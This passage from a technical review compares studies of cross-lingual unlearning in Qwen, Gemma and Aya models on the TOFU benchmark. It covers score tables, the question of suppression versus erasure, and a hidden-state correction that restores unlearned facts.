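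The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on all 200 authors, then made each model unlearn two of them (40 questions in total). Their main method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, in this case a refusal such as "I'm not familiar with that topic" over the true answer. A penalty kept the model's predictions about the remaining authors close to what they had been. For Qwen, they repeated each unlearning run with five random choices of authors.

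The score measures whether an answer means the same as the correct one, even if the wording differs. A separate model estimates the probability that one sentence entails another (P_E), contradicts it (P_C), or does neither (P_N). For a model's answer x and the correct answer y, the score is

S = ½ [P_E(x, y) + P_E(y, x)] · (1 − P_C(x, y)) · (1 − P_N(x, y)).

A good rewording of the correct answer might have an entailment probability of 0.9 in both directions, a contradiction probability of 0.02 and a neutral probability of 0.08. It would score 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.81, or 81 out of 100. A refusal neither entails nor contradicts the correct answer, so it scores close to zero whether or not the weights still hold the fact. The score therefore measures only the model's behaviour. Human judges agreed with the scoring model on 85% to 93% of the sampled answers, depending on the language.

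### How far deletion spread

The table shows Qwen's results when it learned the facts and answered questions in the same language. The last five columns give the change in score after unlearning in each language.

| Learned and tested in | Before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
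| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English lowered scores by 55 points on facts learned in Turkish and 41 points on facts learned in German, but did not lower them on facts learned in Chinese. Some of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, such as the 7-point drop on facts learned in English after unlearning in Chinese, which has a margin of 9 points.

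Xiang and colleagues conclude that deletion spreads more readily between languages that share a script or a family. They also argue that it spreads further from languages that are common in pretraining text, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but not for Chinese. Deletion in Chinese lowered scores on facts learned in English, Russian and Turkish by fewer points than deletion in German did.

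The Turkish result is surprising because Qwen scored only 11 on the English questions before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question leads to much the same internal state as its Turkish translation, but the model can't put the answer into English. To test this, they told the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. For facts learned in English, this raised the score on German questions from 11 to 72, and the scores on Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions by 27 to 30 points. Unlearning also tended to spread more in language pairs with larger gains, but the correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

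The authors' names may also partly explain the spread. With only two authors to unlearn, a model can satisfy the training objective by refusing any question that contains either name. English, German and Turkish spell most names alike, so a refusal tied to a name, like an edit, could spread among them even if they don't share storage. It would spread less easily to Russian or Chinese. Shared spelling can't fully explain the spread, because unlearning in Chinese still lowered scores on the Turkish facts by 17 points. General refusal doesn't explain it either, since scores on the other authors hardly changed outside the unlearned language.

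### Facts with room to fall

When Qwen learned the facts in English, it scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages before any unlearning. Unlearning in English then lowered its Turkish score by 4 points out of a possible 10, which is weak evidence about whether the deletion carried over.

Gemma avoids this floor effect for some languages. After learning the facts only in English, it scored 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 31 in Turkish. Unlearning in English cut these scores to 13, 7 and 2, so most of the transferred knowledge disappeared along with the English answers. This would be expected if the German question depended on the association learned in English.

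Teaching the facts in all five languages also removes the floor effect. Comparing the two kinds of training in Gemma gives a rough test for separate copies, because a model trained on a fact in Russian may have a separate Russian association for it. The table shows how many points scores fell after unlearning in English.

| Tested language | Facts learned only in English | Facts learned in all five languages |
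|---|---|---|
| German | 73 of 86 (85%) | 70 of 97 (72%) |
| Russian | 40 of 47 (85%) | 39 of 97 (40%) |
| Turkish | 29 of 31 (94%) | 76 of 82 (93%) |

The Russian answers survived much more often when the model had also learned the facts in Russian, as the separate-copies account predicts, but the Turkish answers showed no comparable increase. Xiang and colleagues ran each Gemma experiment only once, and one score in the same set of experiments rose by 30 points after unlearning, so the Russian difference is suggestive at best.

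### Suppression or erasure?

A model can stop giving an answer because its weights no longer hold the fact (erasure) or because something blocks the fact on its way to the output (suppression). Xiang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by comparing Qwen's hidden states on the same question before and after unlearning. The states were nearly the same in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply near the output. The states for a question and its translation also stayed about as similar as before in the early and middle layers. Unlearning therefore seems to leave most of the processing that languages share intact and to act mainly where the model turns its result into words. Chinese was an exception, with changes already visible around layers 8 to 18.

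These similarities are indirect evidence, because cosine similarity is high even between unrelated questions. Xiang and colleagues also measured them at the last token of the prompt, but the lookup seems to begin at the subject's name.

Xiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a second experiment by applying a single correction to the unlearned model's hidden states as it answered. This restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They had derived the correction from how a model changes when it unlearns facts about other authors, using only English questions, so it contained none of the deleted answers. The correction helped in all five languages, and much more than random changes of the same size did.

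This suggests suppression because of what such a correction can contain. The change that unlearning makes to the hidden state for question i has two parts,

h′ᵢ − hᵢ = g + εᵢ,

where g is the same for every question and εᵢ is specific to one. Suppose the right answer scores 9 before unlearning and a refusal scores 4. If g adds 7 to the refusal, the model refuses, by 11 to 9, and subtracting g brings the answer back. If unlearning has also cut this answer's score to 0, the loss is in εᵢ, and subtracting g leaves the refusal ahead by 4 to 0. One vector can't supply a different birthplace or prize for each author, so the model must still have held the facts that returned.

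The recovery figures have other possible explanations, though, and some limits:

- They are upper bounds, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction on the deleted facts themselves.
- Training a model to refuse may simply teach it a general habit of refusing, which a general correction would undo. But the correction also recovered facts in Gemma after gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, which don't train refusals.
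- Some restored answers may be guesses. One TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name once it stopped refusing. Applying the correction to a model that never learned these authors would show how often this happens.
- Unlearning may have erased the half that did not return in Qwen, or the correction may have been too crude to recover it.

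Xiang and colleagues also found that the unlearned model's states stay far from those of the original model, before it was trained on any of the authors, and took this as further evidence that the facts remain. But the unlearned model still retains facts about 198 authors that the original was not trained on, so its states should differ even if the deleted facts were gone. A model trained on only those 198 authors would be a better comparison.

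If unlearning mostly suppresses answers, its spread between languages is weak evidence about whether they share a stored record of the fact. Unlearning in English could suppress the Turkish answer even if the model had a separate Turkish record, as long as the late layers treated the two questions alike. A Chinese answer might survive if the Chinese question reaches the same record as the English one by a route that the suppression doesn't block.

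### Two studies of the same benchmark

Two studies from January 2026 used translations of TOFU and drew nearly opposite conclusions. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse on the facts in ten languages, written in seven scripts, then made it unlearn the facts about two authors in one language at a time. The first of their three methods, gradient difference, minimises the simple loss L described earlier. The second adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, and the third is negative preference optimisation.

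Their main measure is the average probability per token of the correct answer a to a question q,

P(a | q)^(1/|a|),

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. They also trained a model on the other 198 authors only, which shows what a perfect deletion would look like. These are the results after unlearning in English:

| Tested language | Before | Model never taught the facts | Gradient difference | With added penalty | Negative preference optimisation |
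|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Farashah and colleagues describe forgetting as "predominantly confined" to the unlearned language. This fits the Hindi row but not the French one, where the second method brought the probability almost down to that of a model never taught the facts. Small changes in the average probability per token can also greatly change the chance that an answer appears word for word. For a 20-token answer, that chance is 44% at an average of 0.96 and about 0.04% at 0.68, though the model might still state the fact in other words. After negative preference optimisation in English, the model still answered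 in French that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait, but after gradient difference it said Paris.

Part of the spread to other languages is collateral damage. Gradient difference in English also lowered the French probabilities for the other 198 authors from 0.97 to 0.87, while negative preference optimisation lowered them only to 0.96. Gradient difference also pushed the probabilities of the English answers below 0.09, the level for a model that had never seen them, which is more than a clean deletion should do.

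The drops were largest in French and Indonesian, which share English's alphabet, although Korean also fell to 0.30 under gradient difference. Farashah and colleagues found that unlearning spread more between languages with similar syntax, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, but they did not test the effect of a shared script. English was not always the strongest source. With the added penalty, unlearning in Russian cut the English probability to 0.19, while unlearning in English cut the Russian probability to 0.35.

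Farashah and colleagues also trained the model to pick "Unknown" instead of stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions. Training in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The model was learning a preference that applies to many questions, which may spread across languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* interprets partial spread across languages as a sign of a shared space. It covers English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, plus Chinese and Hindi written in Latin letters. Its models unlearn 20 authors instead of two. A deletion passes if a statistical test comparing the model's outputs with those of a reference model gives a p-value above 0.1. The paper names the original model as the reference, but models that had not unlearned anything get p-values as low as 10⁻²⁴, so the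 reference is presumably a model that never learned the facts.

The study compared seven unlearning methods. After unlearning in English, six of them failed the test in both English and Spanish in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, so their failure in Spanish is weak evidence about how languages share facts. Only the research group's own method, UNLEARN, passed in both. For Aya-23, UNLEARN's p-values after unlearning in English were 0.25 in Spanish and 0.26 in Italian, but 0.04 in Hindi and 0.05 in Chinese. They were higher, at about 0.15, when Hindi and Chinese were written in Latin letters, so script mattered here as well.

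UNLEARN looks for the directions in the weights that a set of facts uses and removes them by projection. Such a method can delete separate copies together. In the earlier example of a memory that stores one fact under an English key and a Hindi key,

W = u k_enᵀ + u k_hiᵀ,

both entries return the same value u, a vector of length 1. Removing the direction u from the layer's output gives

(I − uuᵀ) W = 0,

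which deletes both entries at once. If UNLEARN's projection works on the output in this way, its spread shows that the languages write similar values, and not necessarily that they share an entry.

Removing only the directions shared by all languages deleted the facts in every language, and removing one language's remaining directions deleted them mainly in that language. The researchers interpret this as a shared store with smaller language-specific parts, but it also fits separate entries for each language that return partly the same value.

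### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method, because the evidence for a shared space is mostly from UNLEARN, which Farashah and colleagues did not test. Results also vary among loss-based methods. When Xiang and colleagues used Chinese questions to unlearn Gemma's English facts, the English score fell by 11 points with direct preference optimisation, 28 with negative preference optimisation and 35 with gradient ascent.

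The studies also differ in their data. Farashah and colleagues taught every fact in all ten languages, so the model could have stored each fact ten times, and five of those languages have a script that none of the others uses. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, deletion carried over most reliably among English, Spanish and Italian, which share an alphabet and many words.

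The studies also set different standards for forgetting. French answers with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.10 in a model never taught the facts, would probably fail a strict statistical test, even though they have lost most of their original probability. A p-value above 0.1 means only that the test found no clear difference, so a rise in the p-value from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't show that the model has forgotten more.

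None of the three studies deleted facts that a model had learned in pretraining. Xiang and colleagues cite recent evidence that unlearning may affect such facts differently.

### Unlearning in several languages at once

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* unlearns the facts in all but one language and tests the one left out. It reports that this always leads to better forgetting than unlearning in any single other language, but its results include exceptions. In Aya-23, unlearning in English alone led to better forgetting in Spanish (p = 0.248) than unlearning in several other languages (p = 0.165). The gains for Hindi and Chinese are also hard to interpret, because the training included the same language in Latin letters.

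Xiang and colleagues give clearer evidence from Qwen models that had learned the facts in all five languages. The table shows the models' scores after unlearning in different sets of languages.

| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| English, German, Russian | 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
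| English, Chinese, Russian | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlearning in several languages at once worked much better than unlearning in one, even for languages not used in the unlearning. Unlearning in English, German or Russian alone lowered the Chinese score by 8, 8 and 7 points, respectively. Unlearning in all three lowered it by 68 points, with a margin of error of 18, which is far more than the sum of the separate drops. Scores on the other authors fell by only 1 or 2 points.

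One explanation is that training on several languages pushes the model to suppress features that the questions share across those languages, and the Chinese question has those features too. But three languages also supply three times as many examples to unlearn, and Xiang and colleagues did not compare multilingual training with equally long training in one language.

Even so, unlearning in three languages left 32 points in Chinese, and only unlearning in all five brought every score to about zero. A developer who wants a model to stop giving a fact should therefore unlearn it in every language in which the model may have learned it. This still may not erase the fact, since the models whose answers came back after the correction had also scored close to zero in the unlearned language.
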